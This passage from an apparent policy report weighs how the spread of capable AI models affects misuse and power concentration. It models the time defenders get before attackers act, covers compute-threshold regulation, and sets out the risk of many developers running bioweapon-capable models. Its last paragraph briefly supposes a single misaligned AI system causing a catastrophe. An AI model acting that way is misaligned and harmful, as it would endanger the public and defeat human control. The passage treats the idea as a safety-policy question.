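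μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

With attackers at the baseline rate of 0.95 a year, defenders who need six months on average succeed 52% of the time in a six-month window. Doubling the window raises this to 64%. Halving the time defenders need raises it to 74%, so helping them act faster improves their odds more than holding the model back for longer. Commey compared four release policies across a wide range of assumptions, and each was best under some of them.

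### Fewer monopolies, more people able to do harm

Fogelson and colleagues expect that where unbounded performance is valuable, power will concentrate among the few companies or countries that can afford to keep increasing their compute. They could charge high prices, dictate terms of use and block applications that threaten their interests. On bounded measures, many developers can eventually offer a comparable model.

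Gundlach and colleagues suggest that powerful AI could become as common as computers, which would spread both its benefits and the power it gives people. Pilz and colleagues add that individuals and small research groups have more varied interests than companies, so they would probably find uses that companies overlook. But power would still be unequal even if models were equally capable, because a developer with a tenth of the leader's chips could run only a tenth as many copies.

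Wide access also lets more people do harm. For some dangerous capabilities, such as guiding a novice through the steps of making a biological weapon, much of the danger appears once a model passes a fixed level. The leader having an even better model doesn't reduce that danger. Suppose every developer with such a model has an independent 1% chance each year of letting it cause a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster in a year is then about 5% with 5 developers and over 99% with 500.

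Rules that cover only the largest training runs would miss most of these developers. Gundlach and colleagues note that American regulation has focused on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and European regulation on models trained with more than 10²⁵. If algorithms improve 2.8-fold a year, a capability that needs 10²⁶ operations today will need only 10²⁵ in a little over two years. At Epoch AI's best guess of tenfold a year, that drop will take one year. Gundlach and colleagues think governments will need either far more monitoring or new targets for regulation, such as data and algorithms. Monitoring small developers more closely would reduce the freedom that makes wide access attractive. Pilz and colleagues suggest controlling what an attacker needs after getting advice from a model, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA.

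Near a ceiling, the leader no longer has a much better model, but it can still run more copies, or faster ones. Defenders may also be able to use this advantage to find software faults before attackers do. This may not be enough in biology. Pilz and colleagues warn that even a very capable protein model might not find a cure for a toxic agent that a weaker model had helped to design.

The spread of capable models raises the same problem for alignment. If one misaligned system could cause a catastrophe, as some researchers fear, safety depends on the worst model that anyone can run. If many well-behaved systems could contain a bad one, the average model matters more, and wide access could make the world safer.
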